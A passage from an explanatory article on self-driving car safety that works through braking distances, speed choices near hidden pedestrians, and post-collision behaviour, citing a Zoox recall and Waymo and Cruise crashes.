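Software that settled on "cyclist" would use 10 percent instead, and might not slow down.

If a detection is wrong, slowing gently does much less harm than an emergency stop, so it makes sense at a much lower probability that a person is there. In the earlier example, a car at 50 km/h that first recognised a person 15 metres away hit them at 32 km/h. At 40 km/h, it would have stopped in 14.4 metres, just short of the person. To slow from 50 to 40 km/h by that point at a mild 2 m/s², with the same half-second delay, it would have to respond to an uncertain detection about 39 metres away.

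The same reasoning applies to people the sensors can't detect yet. With the same delay and braking, a car can stop within 5 metres only at 20 km/h (about 12 mph) or less. The Waymo taxi in Santa Monica was doing about 17 mph when a child ran out from behind an SUV. Driving at 12 mph instead of 17 adds about 5 seconds for every 100 metres, which seems worthwhile outside a school at drop-off time, though the extra time would add up if the car slowed down beside every parked vehicle in a city.

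After a collision, or whenever someone may be on the ground nearby, the safest response is usually for the car to stay put. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) covers 270 Zoox vehicles whose software could lose track of a person lying right beside them when the car was stopped, about to set off or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second. The car might then drive on. At higher speeds, according to the recall, losing track of the person was highly unlikely, and a separate system would detect any impact and alert remote staff. But an alert protects the person only if the car also waits for staff to answer, and in the scooter crash that led to the recall, the car still began to move.

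Zoox paused its driverless cars and installed new software in all of its vehicles on public roads within two weeks. It didn't explain in the recall how the update works. One solution would be for the software to treat anyone last detected close to the car as still there until the sensors have a clear view of that spot and find it empty. If the person could be under the car, where the sensors can't see, someone would have to check. The car might then block a lane for several minutes even though the person had already walked away.

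Waymo said in a statement quoted in Fox News' *Driverless Waymo vehicle strikes child in California* (2026) that, after the Santa Monica crash, the child stood up and walked to the pavement, and the car "remained stopped" before moving to the side of the road. Cruise's taxi also tried to pull over after its collision, but the woman was still underneath it. Waymo didn't explain in the statement whether its software or an employee decided it was safe to move.
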